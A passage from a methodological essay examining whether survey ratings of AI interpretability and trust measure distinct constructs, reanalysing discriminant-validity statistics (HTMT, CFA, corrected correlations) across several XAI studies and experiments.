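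Comparing the fit of a one-factor and a two-factor model is more common, but in a large sample that test will distinguish even two factors that correlate at 0.98. The confidence interval for the correlation, however, is wide in small samples. In Rönkkö and Cho's simulations with 100 people, three items per scale and a true correlation of 0.70, estimates typically varied by about 0.15 in either direction. The upper limit would often be around 0.85, which is in the marginal range. With 250 people it would usually be just under 0.80. Many XAI experiments have too few participants to show that two constructs are distinct, even if they are.

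The CFA must also allow for items that reflect both constructs. In the simulations, when a third of the items on one scale also reflected the other scale's factor and the model ignored this, a true correlation of 0.70 was estimated at 0.82. When two-thirds did, the estimate rose to 0.89. A model that allowed for the overlap estimated 0.69. If a trust questionnaire includes items about understanding or predictability, a CFA that assigns those items only to trust will therefore exaggerate how closely trust and perceived interpretability are related.

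### Pooling good and bad systems

Suppose eight people rate their understanding and trust on a 7-point scale. Four see a poor system and four see a good one.

| System | Ratings (understanding, trust) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) | 0 |
| Good | (5, 5), (5, 7), (7, 5), (7, 7) | 0 |
| Both together | All eight pairs | 0.80 |

Among people who saw the same system, knowing how well someone understood it says nothing about how far they trusted it. But the good system raised both ratings by 4 points, and this shift produces a correlation of 0.80 in the pooled data. The reason is that covariances add up:

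total covariance = covariance within systems + covariance between system averages

Here the two ratings have a covariance of 0 within systems and 4 between systems, and each has a total variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is 4/5.

Pooling can also lower a correlation. People might understand one system well but trust it little because an explanation reveals its flaws, while they trust another system that is opaque but accurate. Swapping the trust ratings of the two groups in the table would make the pooled correlation −0.80.

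In Scharowski and colleagues' data, the corrected correlation between trust and distrust was only about −0.5 among people who had watched the same video, compared with −0.77 in the pooled data. Average trust and average distrust across the four videos correlate at −0.998, calculated from the published means, so comparing only the averages would make distrust look like the exact reverse of trust.

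Trust and situational trust also correlate less strongly within videos. In the longer analysis, their correlation was 0.86 in the pooled data, and the published means and standard deviations imply about 0.74 within a video. The lower figure still needs correcting for measurement error, but the pooled reliabilities are too high to use, because people who saw the same video differ less in their trust while the random error stays the same size. If the situational scales had a pooled reliability of 0.90, their reliability within a video would be only about 0.67, and the corrected correlation would be 0.94. If the pooled reliability was 0.95, the corrected correlation would be 0.84. So general and situational trust remain closely related when everyone has seen the same system, while the correlation between trust and distrust weakens considerably.

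The simplest solution is to calculate the correlation within each system and average the results. If each person rates several systems, a multilevel model can split each rating into a part for the system, a part for the person and a remainder. The correlation between system averages is worth reporting if researchers want to rank systems, but estimating it takes many systems. With two, it is always 1 or −1 unless the systems have the same average on either rating.

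### Shared format, shared moment and halo

Correlations within a system can still be too high. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, showed 340 people videos of six driving scenarios, most of them with explanations of what the automated vehicle (AV) was doing. After each video, participants used 7-point scales to answer six items on situational trust, such as "The AV made a safe judgment in this situation", and five items from the ESS, such as whether the explanation was satisfying.

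This is a sensible way to collect ratings, but people may answer both questionnaires alike for several reasons. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will do so on both, because the two scales have the same format. Someone who is tired or irritated during the fourth video will carry that into both sets of answers. And a viewer who was impressed by the drive may rate the explanation generously without thinking about it separately. This halo effect is the hardest to remove. Changing the answer format or asking one set of questions a day later would weaken the other two effects, but a person who likes the AV will probably still like it the next day.

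We can work out how much these effects matter. Suppose a share m of the reliable variation in each score comes from something the scores have in common, such as response style or liking, and the rest comes from the two constructs, which correlate at φ. The corrected correlation will then be

r corrected = φ(1 − m) + m

If understanding and trust correlate at 0.40, we would observe a correlation of 0.55 when m is 0.25 and 0.70 when m is 0.50. When m is 0.50, even two unrelated constructs would appear to correlate at 0.50. Correcting for unreliability or using a longer questionnaire wouldn't help, because a habit that affects every item makes the answers consistent and so counts as reliable variation.

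For trust and distrust, a habit of agreeing has the opposite effect, because it raises both scores while the constructs push them apart. If the two constructs were exact opposites (φ = −1), the formula would give −1 + 2m. An m of about 0.12 would then produce −0.77, and an m of 0.25 would produce the −0.5 found within videos.

Avetisyan and colleagues also paused each scenario and asked multiple-choice questions, such as which road user was in front of the AV and what would need attention if the video resumed. Liking the AV does not make answers more correct, so the halo should barely affect these scores. But the scores measure awareness of the traffic, and similar questions about the AV's reasoning would measure demonstrated understanding, neither of which is perceived interpretability. A low correlation between the quiz and the ESS could mean that the two methods give different results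 for one construct or that they measure two constructs. A second method helps in Campbell and Fiske's sense only if it measures the same trait as the first.

### Why the size of the correlation doesn't settle it

Two different constructs can correlate very highly even without method effects. Rönkkö and Cho give the example of biological sex and gender identity, which can correlate above 0.99 in a population, though one is biological, the other is psychological, and they have different causes and consequences. Similarly, if people almost always trusted the models they understood, because they understood them, understanding and trust would correlate highly, but explaining a model would still be different from vouching for it.

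The choice of sample can also produce a high correlation. Rönkkö and Cho describe a researcher who studies hair colour and gender but recruits only blonde men and dark-haired women. The two variables are indistinguishable in that sample, although they are nearly unrelated in the wider population. An XAI study has the same problem if the systems with clear explanations are also the accurate ones. When a correlation is unexpectedly high, Rönkkö and Cho suggest checking whether the definitions overlap, then whether the measurement model is wrong, and only then collecting different data. For XAI, the new data would have to include clear explanations of poor models and unclear explanations of good ones.

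Two ratings can also correlate weakly even though they measure the same thing. Suppose one thermometer works only above freezing and another only below, and each shows zero outside its range. Their readings correlate at only about 0.45, although both measure temperature. Rönkkö and Cho say that happiness and sadness may likewise be opposite ends of one mood scale, and they warn that the usual tests of discriminant validity don't directly apply to such pairs.

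Trust and distrust may be another such pair. If the trust items mainly distinguish among people who are fairly confident in a system, and the distrust items among people who are fairly suspicious of it, the two scores could correlate weakly even if trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension. The floor effect in the trust ratings of the failing systems would then occur because the trust items can't register lower levels of trust. The TPA's place in the "no problem" class therefore doesn't show that trust and distrust are two constructs.

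## Do interpretability and trust ratings separate in survey data?

Few researchers have asked the same people to rate interpretability and trust and reported how closely the two ratings are related after correcting for random error. Naveed and colleagues ran the most direct test while comparing explanations for a fake-review detector, and found the two ratings almost indistinguishable.

### Understandability and trust in the fake-review study

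Naveed and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge whether product reviews were fake and to explain each verdict in everyday language. The explanations drew on cues that ten interviewees had called suspicious, such as contradictory stories or generic praise. For comparison, another classifier highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict. Each of the 166 participants saw six reviews with both explanations and answered 13 items per review. Three items covered understandability, and two each covered satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load.

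Respondents compared explanations, for example by choosing which was easier to understand or which increased trust in the system's decision more. They answered on a five-point scale from "Much better Word-highlighting" to "Much better Language-based".

Naveed and colleagues fitted a CFA with one factor per construct. These are some of the correlations:

| Pair of constructs | Correlation between factors | HTMT |
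|---|---|---|
| Understandability and trust | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Understandability and satisfaction | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trust and decision support | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Trust and persuasiveness | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Understandability and cognitive load | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Trust and cognitive load | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Understandability and trust fail the Fornell-Larcker comparison because their correlation is well above 0.84, the square root of the average variance extracted for both. All ten pairs among the five constructs other than cognitive load have an HTMT above 0.85. Naveed and colleagues conclude that discriminant validity was insufficient and suspect halo effects.

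With an α of 0.88 for understandability and 0.83 for trust, two items from the same scale correlate at about 0.71 on average. Since the HTMT is 0.97, an understandability item and a trust item correlate at about 0.69. So a participant's answer about which explanation was clearer predicts their answer about trust almost as well as it predicts their answer to another question about clarity. Without correction for measurement error, the scale scores correlate at about 0.83, close to the 0.85 that Scharowski and colleagues found between two trust questionnaires.

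The estimate of 0.97 is also uncertain. Treating the reliabilities as exact and all 996 ratings as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.95 to 0.99. But each person gave six ratings. If those six carried no more information than one, the interval would be about 0.91 to 1.02, which reaches the range where Rönkkö and Cho say the data cannot distinguish two scales.

The low correlations with cognitive load might mean that participants distinguished between constructs when the difference was clear, but they could also arise if participants read the items in different ways. Cognitive load has the only items for which agreement counts against an explanation. One item says that it was "more mentally demanding" to understand the explanation. A participant who ticks "Much better Language-based" for this item could mean that the language-based explanation was more demanding, or that it was better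 because it was less demanding. Mixed readings would make cognitive load look distinct whether or not it is. A similar problem could affect the TPA's distrust items.

### How far the fake-review result generalises

The comparative format probably raised the correlations, because someone who prefers the written explanation can easily choose the same side on every item. Most participants did prefer it, with averages of 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust on a scale from −2 to +2. Much of the variation therefore came from how strongly people preferred the text, and from the minority who saw no difference or preferred the highlighting. If participants had rated each explanation separately, some might have found the highlighting hard to follow and still trusted the classifier.

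The explanations also gave participants little reason to separate the two ratings. ChatGPT was instructed to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language", so the explanations were meant to raise both trust and understanding. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so no participant saw a clear explanation of a wrong verdict, which a careful reader should rate high on understanding and low on trust.

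Pooling the six rounds mixes correlations that come from people preferring the same kind of explanation throughout with correlations that come from changes in a person's ratings from one review to the next. A multilevel CFA could test, for example, whether a person's trust and understandability ratings rose together in a round where a contradiction in the review made its written explanation especially convincing, but Naveed and colleagues treated all the ratings alike.

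The content of the two trust items is a more serious limitation than their number. Having only two makes the estimate less certain, but the correction for measurement error keeps the short scale from pushing it towards 1 or 0. Both items are about whether the AI's decision was right, and neither covers the system's purpose or the respondent's own vulnerability. They are also about how the explanation affected the respondent's trust, so people may answer from the common belief that clear explanations earn trust.

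Naveed and colleagues kept the six constructs separate in their later analyses because each was reliable and earlier researchers had distinguished them, but they describe any differences between constructs as provisional. I would go further for understandability and trust, because their scores correlate at 0.97 and the 0.09-point gap between them could come entirely from how the items are worded. The study is good evidence that people make one overall judgement when they choose between two explanations, but much weaker evidence about how they rate a single system.

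### Transparency factors inside trust questionnaires

Some trust questionnaires include items on transparency, and a CFA can show whether those items form a separate factor. They did in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, which surveyed 934 people on Tencent's survey platform in December 2025. The researchers ran an exploratory analysis on the first wave of 455 people and a CFA on the second wave of 479. Ten of the original 14 items remained, in three groups: instrumental trust (capability and stable performance), relational trust (care and emotional understanding), and what the researchers call transparency-grounded trust.

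In the exploratory factor analysis, the transparency items loaded between 0.71 and 0.76 on their own factor and at most 0.10 on the others. In the confirmatory factor analysis, a three-factor model fit far better than a one-factor model (CFI 0.967 vs. 0.767; RMSEA 0.071 vs. 0.179). The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) was 0.708 between transparency and instrumental trust, and 0.625 between transparency and relational trust.

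Transparency and instrumental trust failed the Fornell-Larcker comparison, but this reflects weak instrumental trust items as much as overlap between the constructs. The average variance extracted for those items was only 0.468, so any correlation above 0.68 would have failed.

The Chinese survey's numbers would contradict the fake-review study if its transparency items measured perceived interpretability, but they measure how much a person wants transparency as a condition for trust. All three items begin "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could", and then mention explaining how they work, explaining their outputs, or giving sources. Someone could strongly agree whether they find chatbots completely opaque or already fairly clear.

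The researchers based this wording on 68 interviews at a high school, in which students and teachers described checking an AI's answers against other sources and trusting it less when they couldn't. One participant linked confidence in important information to having references to look up. The conditional items capture this attitude well, but they can't show whether people who feel they understand a chatbot also trust it.

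The shared opening is probably part of why the items form a factor. Ratings of three sentences that begin with the same ten words will correlate even if the endings are quite different. The relation to behaviour also fits the idea that transparency scores reflect a desire for safeguards. When the researchers entered all three subscales in one regression, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes.

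Another questionnaire, TrustSix, does include transparency as a dimension of trust, alongside others such as performance and vigilance. A conference abstract published by ENBIS (2024), a European network of industrial statisticians, reports that 883 people rated three fictional systems, one each for detecting skin cancer, identifying poisonous mushrooms and driving a car. The researchers used a bifactor rotation, which lets every item reflect both a general factor and a more specific one, and found a global trust factor and five specific factors.

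This pattern lies between complete separation and a single construct. Answers about transparency vary partly with the rest of the questionnaire and partly with each other. We would also expect a general factor from a halo effect, since liking a system would raise its ratings on all six dimensions. The analysis can't distinguish a halo effect from real trust based on several grounds.

The pooled flight-simulator experiments still show the clearest separation within trust questionnaires, between understanding an alarm and judging its performance or purpose. The students had used the same alarm over many trials, so they had more chance to notice that they understood it but could not depend on it.

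### Körber's understanding subscale

Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire has one subscale for understanding/predictability and another for trust, so it seems well suited to testing whether the two ratings separate. Researchers who use it get both scores from the same people but seldom report the correlation between them.

Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. They were developing a questionnaire on whether people think an AI acts in line with their values, and they gave 225 participants all of Körber's subscales for comparison. Each participant watched or read one of four scenarios. In two, a car turned left, either riskily or carefully. In the other two, a travel agent planned a trip to London, either correctly or for the wrong London.

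The new questionnaire has two parts. Value manifestation covers whether the system's actions match what the user wanted, and value understanding covers whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user (not whether the user understands the system). Hegemann and colleagues report the HTMT between each part and each of Körber's subscales.

| Körber's subscale | Value manifestation | Value understanding |
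|---|---|---|
| Understanding/predictability | 0.707 | 0.503 |
| Trust in automation | 0.627 | 0.649 |
| Reliability/competence | 0.759 | 0.640 |

The understanding and trust subscales have slightly different correlations with other measures, which they should not if they measured the same construct. Understanding correlates more strongly with the system's actions than with its apparent grasp of the user, whereas trust correlates about equally with both.

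Wording may also explain this difference. All five value-manifestation items are negative, and Hegemann and colleagues reverse the scores. Two of Körber's four understanding items are also negative, since they are about how hard it is to foresee the system's next action. The two trust items and all eight value-understanding items are positive. If people differ in how they respond to negative wording, that would strengthen the correlation between understanding and value manifestation, whatever constructs the items measure.

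The figures also leave the correlation between understanding and trust almost completely open. Two variables that correlate at a and b with a third can correlate with each other at any value between

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] and ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

With a = 0.503 and b = 0.649, the upper limit on the correlation between understanding and trust is 0.98. With the figures for value manifestation, 0.707 and 0.627, the lower limit is −0.11. Understanding and trust could therefore be unrelated or almost perfectly correlated in these data. Hegemann and colleagues could settle this for their sample by reporting the HTMT value for understanding and trust.

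The structure of Körber's questionnaire is also less certain than its six subscales suggest. The expert checklist in the HRI Scale Database records no follow-up test of the factors. According to the project notes on Ecosyste.ms' *tia trust in automation questionnaire* page, Körber's first analysis produced no factor for the items on the developers' intentions, and a revised questionnaire might need more trust items. The two current trust items ask about trust very directly, while the questionnaire's definition of trust is closer to a willingness to be vulnerable. If understanding and trust separate in Körber's questionnaire, that result would therefore apply only to trust as measured by these two items.

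### Transparency questionnaires and trust

The clearest figure relating an interpretability questionnaire to trust comes from the SIPA scale, which measures how transparent, understandable and predictable a system's information processing seems. In *Perceived System Predictability*, SIPA correlated at 0.424 with a trust scale called FOST. The paper notes that earlier work had also found a link between SIPA and trust.

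Random error lowers this figure only a little. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), researchers gave a nine-item version of SIPA to students who had played a cooperative card game with an AI and to 182 people who had used a chatbot. Its α was between 0.85 and 0.92. If SIPA's reliability was 0.85 and FOST's was 0.80, the corrected correlation is

0.424 / √(0.85 × 0.80) = 0.51

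Even if both reliabilities were only 0.70, the corrected correlation would be 0.61, which is far below 0.97 and below any cutoff in use. Only a very large sampling error could close the gap.

Trust was also more closely related to SIPA's predictability items than to its transparency and understandability items. Other questionnaires that count predictability as part of interpretability may therefore owe some of their correlation with trust to their predictability items. The feeling of understanding a system seems to be less closely related to trust than the full SIPA scale is.

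The contrast with the fake-review study has at least two possible causes. People use SIPA to rate the system, while Naveed and colleagues' items compare explanations. Most of the fake-review items also begin "The explanation", and this shared wording may have made people's answers more alike. But the SIPA figure is a simple correlation between total scores, so without a CFA of all the items together, we can't tell whether some SIPA items belong with trust.

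The TechTra scales, which Hein and colleagues developed in three studies, were an opportunity to test this for a broader definition of transparency. One scale measures how transparent a technology seems ("It seems transparent to me") and the other how transparent people want it to be ("It should be transparent to me"). Each has ten items, which complete the sentence. In the first study, 191 people rated their washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot. In the second, 23 user experience professionals assessed the scales. In the third, 73 people talked to a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. The robot estimated their age and recognised a flower, and for about half of the participants it also explained how. Those participants rated its transparency at 4.69 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.96 for the others.

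Hein and colleagues did not include a trust questionnaire in any of these studies, so they don't report how transparency correlates with trust. Their results do bear on whether all ratings express a general liking. In the robot study, perceived transparency correlated at 0.59 to 0.62 (ignoring the sign) with the three parts of another questionnaire on robot transparency, but at only 0.13 with positive emotions and 0.10 with how stimulating the robot seemed. I would expect those last two correlations to be much higher if people had simply been rating how much they liked the robot. But with 73 people, the 95% confidence interval for 0.13 runs from about −0.10 to 0.35, and in the first study perceived transparency correlated at 0.40 with people's attitude to the technology.

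One TechTra item covers whether it is transparent to users how much they can trust the product. A professional in the second study objected that trust results from transparency and shouldn't be counted as a component of it. Hein and colleagues agreed that trust results from transparency, but replied that the item is about whether people can tell how far to trust the product, not whether they trust it.

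People answered the trustworthiness item much like the others. In the first study, it correlated at 0.69 with the rest of the item pool, compared with 0.72 for the item on how the product works. Judging a product's trustworthiness may be part of finding it transparent. Or respondents may have read the shared opening, "It seems transparent to me", and paid less attention to what followed.

Other researchers have treated a link with trust as support for their transparency scale. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), people who saw a more transparent robot also reported 0.38 standard deviations more moral trust in it. This is reasonable evidence that the scale measures something relevant, but not that it measures something distinct from trust, because a scale that simply measured trust would have produced the same result.

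### Structural-equation studies

Many survey researchers model perceived explainability as a cause of trust. They use structural equation modelling, which combines a measurement model for each construct with hypothesized causal paths between the constructs. In an early and influential study, Shin (2021) distinguished explainability from causability, the user's sense that an explanation gives a meaningful causal account, and found that both contributed to trust.

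*Explainability, Safety Cues, and Trust in GenAI Advisors* (2025) presents a similar model for generative AI, based on 365 responses. It defines perceived transparency as feeling able to trace an assistant's reasoning, steps and sources. The researchers separate this from perceived guardrails, which are clear limits and refusals, because they think earlier studies confused the two. They found that transparency affected people's intention to use the assistants through trust. However, they assumed that transparency leads to trust, and the same correlations could arise if people who already trust an assistant also assume they can follow its reasoning.

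Researchers usually check discriminant validity before they interpret such arrows, and recent studies that report the check tend to pass it. *Navigating the Human Side of AI* reports a survey about AI in recruitment, with a model of ten constructs that include AI transparency and trust in AI systems. The HTMT values for the 45 pairs of constructs range from 0.035 to 0.553. In *Trust by design in AI-augmented procurement systems*, all HTMT values are below 0.85, and the constructs also meet the Fornell-Larcker criterion.

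These results are some evidence for separation. If a general liking of AI had dominated the answers in the recruitment survey, the highest HTMT among its ten constructs would have exceeded 0.553. But that survey asked about quite different things, such as technostress and employer support, which may have encouraged people to consider each question separately.

A pass in such a study still says little about interpretability and trust in general, because of how researchers choose the items. Suppose that all items correlate at 0.50 because they all reflect a general liking, and that the items within each scale are near-paraphrases, which adds 0.25 to their correlations with each other. Then

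HTMT = 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67

The interpretability and trust scales easily pass tests of whether they are distinct, although they differ only in wording. Researchers tend to get this result when they choose three or four very similar items for each construct or drop items that fit badly. Printing each construct's items together can have the same effect. The broader a scale is, the harder it is to pass these tests.

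In the procurement study, the researchers also tested for a bias common to all the answers by adding a factor that every item could reflect. The CFI changed by at most 0.01, but this doesn't rule out a halo. If liking raises all the ratings roughly in proportion to their loadings, the original model already accounts for it through higher correlations between the constructs. The added factor then has almost nothing left to explain, however strong the halo is.

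Trust also overlaps with constructs other than interpretability. In *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), the HTMT between trust and perceived usefulness was 0.904 (interval 0.850 to 0.948), compared with 0.681 between trust and ease of use. The researchers note the overlap but consider the results generally supportive of distinct constructs, partly because the interval excludes 1. Under Rönkkö and Cho's classification, the upper limit of 0.948 indicates a moderate problem. If people have trouble separating usefulness from trust, the overlap between understandability and trust in the fake-review study may reflect a general difficulty in separating favourable judgements about AI.

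### The studies together

The table below lists the studies that gave both interpretability and trust items to the same people. Correlations are corrected for measurement error unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Instruments | Sample or setting | Correlation | Test | Do the ratings separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naveed and colleagues | Three understandability items and two trust items, all comparative | 166 people, 996 ratings | 0.97 | CFA, HTMT, Fornell-Larcker | No |
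| *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* | Three conditional transparency items and three on capability | 479 people in the CFA | 0.71 | CFA, HTMT; fails Fornell-Larcker | Yes, but the items do not rate perceived transparency |
| ENBIS | TrustSix, with transparency as one dimension | 883 people, three fictional systems | Not reported | Bifactor rotation | Partly |
| Flight-simulator reanalysis (2024) | TPA and a three-part trust scale with items on understanding | 129 students | Small to medium effects | Multilevel CFA | Yes, for a simple alarm |
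| Hegemann and colleagues | Körber's understanding and trust subscales | 225 people, four scenarios | Not reported; −0.11 to 0.98 is possible | HTMT with a third construct only | Untested |
| *Perceived System Predictability* | SIPA and FOST | Validation of a predictability scale | 0.42 uncorrected, about 0.5 corrected | Correlation of total scores | Probably |
| *Navigating the Human Side of AI* | Items on AI transparency and on trust in AI | AI in recruitment | At most 0.55 | HTMT, Fornell-Larcker | Yes, for these items |
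| *Trust by design in AI-augmented procurement systems* | Items on explainability and on trust | AI in procurement | Below 0.85 | CFA, HTMT, Fornell-Larcker | Yes, for these items |
| Newen and colleagues | ESS and a reworded German TPA | 196 people | Not reported | None | Untested |

The correlations range from about 0.5 to 0.97, and the highest comes from the study whose design did most to raise the correlation. I think this weakly favours two constructs whose ratings often rise and fall together over a single construct. The lower correlations come from scales that researchers chose or shortened for one survey, and from total scores analysed without an item-level model.

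### The ESS and the TPA

XAI researchers most often use the ESS to rate explanations and the TPA to measure trust, so a test of this pair would be the most useful. No study appears to report a joint factor model, an HTMT value or a corrected correlation for the two scales.

Newen and colleagues compared explanations of an image classifier and had all 196 participants answer both the Explanation Satisfaction Scale (ESS) and a trust questionnaire, so their data could show whether satisfaction and trust ratings separate. They report the correlation between trust and distrust, −0.6, but not the correlation of either with the ESS.

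That correlation would have been hard to interpret in any case. The researchers had replaced "the system" with "the explanation" in the TPA, so both questionnaires were about the explanation. In their version of the ESS, respondents rated whether the explanation "lets me know how trustworthy the learner is", and in one of the reworded trust items they rated whether the explanation is trustworthy. Neither questionnaire let respondents report that they trusted the classifier but found its explanation confusing.

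Earlier in the same study, participants also rated two classifiers on trustworthiness, reliability, competence, accuracy and understandability. Newen and colleagues averaged the five ratings to measure whether people trusted the better classifier more. Across classifiers and scenarios, α ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, which implies an average correlation between the ratings of about 0.5 to 0.7. This shows that a trust score can include understandability and still have a high α. If a classifier became clearer but less trusted, its score could stay the same.

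Other studies have paired the ESS with different trust questionnaires. Avetisyan and colleagues gave five ESS items and a situational trust scale to 340 people, enough for a CFA of both questionnaires. Abarca and colleagues gave the ESS and an adapted version of Körber's questionnaire to only 20 people, too few for any factor model. Three of their ten trust items also mention explanations, including one that asks whether respondents feel confident in relying on the model's outputs "after receiving explanations". Participants who disliked the explanations could therefore have scored low on both questionnaires, even if their trust in the model had not changed.

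## Do the ratings respond to different causes and predict different behaviour?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who rated understanding and trust in one sitting, without any experimental change that might affect the two ratings differently. Researchers can improve either a model's explanations or its predictions, keep the other the same, and see which ratings change. They can also check whether the two ratings predict different later behaviour.

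### How an experiment separates two constructs

Suppose that both ratings reflect only a general liking of the system. Any change that raises liking then raises the understanding and trust ratings in proportion to their loadings, so the ratio of the two gains is always the same. If E is a change in the explanations and A a change in accuracy, a single liking implies

ΔUₑ / ΔTₑ = ΔUₐ / ΔTₐ

where ΔU and ΔT are the gains in the understanding and trust ratings. For example, if clearer explanations raise understanding by 0.6 points and trust by 0.3, then a more accurate model that raises trust by 0.4 should raise rated understanding by 0.8. If it raises rated understanding by only 0.1, the two ratings can't both be measures of liking alone.

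A significant effect on one rating but not the other is much weaker evidence that the ratings measure distinct constructs. The second rating may have a lower loading, or the sample may have been too small to detect the gain that the ratio predicts. The clearest evidence would be a change that raises one rating and lowers the other, because a single liking for the system can't do that if it raises scores on both.

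Factor analysis can't show whether ratings respond to different causes or predict different behaviour, because it uses only the way answers vary together in one sample. Distinct attitudes can load on a single factor because of which systems were rated, and near-paraphrased questions can produce an extra factor within a single attitude. A halo effect raises the correlation between ratings, but they can still respond to some changes in different proportions.

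One weakness of experiments is that a change can affect a single item because of how that item is worded. A caption that begins "The reasons for this decision are" might raise agreement with an item about knowing the system's reasons without changing ratings on other items about understanding. Researchers therefore need several items for each construct.

*It seems smart but it acts stupid* describes an experiment that covers half of this test. Participants estimated the jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. The researchers separately varied the model's accuracy (high or low) and whether its explanations were human-like. Trust was higher for the accurate model and rose over the 20 cases, but human-like explanations did not generally raise it. Trust ratings therefore respond to accuracy when the explanations stay the same. A full test would also ask the same people how well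 they understood the model. If human-like explanations raised only the understanding ratings and accuracy raised only the trust ratings, that would be strong evidence for two constructs.

### The meta-analysis of explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and estimated a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call it moderate in some places and weak in others, but it is weak by the convention they cite.

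The results varied a great deal between studies. I², the share of the variation that sampling error doesn't explain, was 78%. The true correlations had a variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095, so the true correlation in a new study would usually lie between 0.01 and 0.38.

It is unclear which variables the 90 correlations relate. Atf and Lewis call explainability the independent variable and trust the dependent variable, which suggests experiments in which some people got an explanation and others did not. But they selected studies that reported statistics such as correlation coefficients and composite reliability, which are more typical of surveys. They don't list the studies or identify which were experiments and which were surveys. They also count 30 studies that measured trust with interviews or observations, and don't explain how these produced a correlation.

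If the pooled figure is the effect of giving people explanations, it corresponds to a gain in trust of about 0.40 standard deviations. That would be useful to a designer but irrelevant to discriminant validity, because the presence of an explanation is not a rating. If the figure is instead a correlation between two ratings, it bears directly on discriminant validity. With reliabilities of 0.80, the correlation would be only about 0.25 after correction for measurement error, and the two ratings would be clearly distinct.

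Indirect evidence about the types of studies pooled is mixed. The narrow interval of the fixed-effect estimate implies roughly 35,000 participants, or about 390 per study, which is closer to the size of a survey than of a typical XAI experiment. However, when the same people rate both attributes, the ratings usually correlate much more strongly than 0.196. *Perceived System Predictability* reports that Schrills and colleagues, who developed SIPA, found correlations with trust between 0.55 and 0.84 in three samples, well above the 0.42 in the paper's own sample. All four correlations are above the range we would expect from the meta-analysis. Until someone sorts the 90 studies by type, the pooled figure can't count as evidence for or against two constructs.

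### Perceived predictability, trust and correct prediction

*Perceived System Predictability* has the most informative experiment so far, because Schuff, Adel and Vu measured perceived predictability, trust and demonstrated understanding in the same people. Their perceived system predictability (PSP) scale has six items, cut down and reworded from an initial 60 after ratings by six experts and written interviews with 25 people from the target population. Two items are about whether the system is predictable at all, two about whether the respondent has seen enough of its behaviour, and two about whether its decisions have a pattern or a reason.

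In the first study, a fictional system sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. People rated a consistent system about 2 points higher on the 7-point scale than one whose outputs were close to random. PSP ratings can therefore track how predictable a system really is.

The second study used a working classifier that decides whether a restaurant review is positive or negative by adding up scores for its words. It makes systematic mistakes, such as classing "I do not like it!" as negative but "I don't like it!" as positive. Each of 200 participants studied 20 of its decisions, predicted its decisions on 20 new sentences, and then filled in the PSP scale, SIPA, the trust scale FOST and a questionnaire on how much they enjoy thinking.

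The researchers divided the participants into eight groups of 25. Six groups saw the exact classifier with either no explanations, heatmaps over the words or bar charts of the words' importance. Half of those six groups could also type in their own sentences. The other two groups saw no explanations and a classifier with medium or high random noise in its word scores.

| Change to the system | PSP rating | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
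|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps instead of bar charts | Higher (p = 0.010) | Lower (p = 0.005) | No detectable difference |
| Heatmaps instead of no explanation | Higher, not significant (p = 0.06) | Lower (p = 0.004) | No detectable difference |
| Random noise | No detectable change | No detectable change (p = 0.07) | About 15 to 17 percentage points lower |

In the first row, heatmaps raised perceived predictability but lowered trust, compared with bar charts that gave the same information. A single overall liking could not move the two ratings in opposite directions.

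Schuff and colleagues estimated each effect with the other ratings held constant, so the opposite signs in the table don't prove that the raw averages moved in opposite directions. Suppose heatmaps lowered trust by half a standard deviation and left PSP unchanged. Since PSP and trust correlate at 0.558, people who saw heatmaps would then have PSP scores about 0.28 standard deviations higher than other people with the same trust score. The opposite signs still count against the idea that a single liking drives both ratings, because that would give both adjusted effects the same sign.

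The effect is also small and fragile. It is 0.30 points on the 7-point scale for people who only looked at the explanations. Among those who typed in their own sentences, heatmaps scored about 0.1 points lower than bar charts, based on the published coefficients.

Holding the other ratings constant causes a bigger problem for the noise result. SIPA correlates with PSP at 0.856. If noise lowered both scores by half a standard deviation, a model that held SIPA constant would show a drop in PSP of about 0.07 standard deviations. The ratings may have fallen with the added noise without the analysis detecting it. Comparing the unadjusted averages would show whether they did.

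If participants did not notice the noise, Schuff and colleagues have a plausible explanation. People can easily tell whether a restaurant review is positive, so participants may have mistaken their own judgement of a sentence for knowledge of the system. They could not do this with the shapes, and there the ratings tracked the system's consistency. Similarly, in an education study that Schuff and colleagues cite, students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt that they had learned less.

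It is also uncertain that explanations have no effect on correct predictions. Heatmaps raised the share of correct predictions by an estimated 5 percentage points over no explanation, with an interval from about −1 to 11.

### Predicting correctness from the two ratings

Schuff and colleagues also reversed the analysis and used the ratings to predict how many of the classifier's decisions a person predicted correctly. Higher PSP was associated with more correct predictions, and higher trust with fewer.

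PSP is linked to correctness only when the model holds the other variables constant. On its own, PSP correlated with correctness at 0.05 (p = 0.48), so a researcher who has only someone's PSP score learns almost nothing about whether that person can predict the system. Trust may account for the difference. If trust correlated with correctness at −0.20, holding it constant would turn a correlation of 0.05 for PSP into a standardised coefficient of about 0.23.

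The negative link with trust follows from the task, in which the classifier was wrong on 10 of the 20 test sentences. Someone who trusted it to be right would wrongly expect it to call "Not too bad at all!" positive, when it calls the sentence negative. Participants who had worked out its quirks had good reason not to trust it. With an accurate classifier, people who trusted it would make better predictions, and the link would probably become positive.

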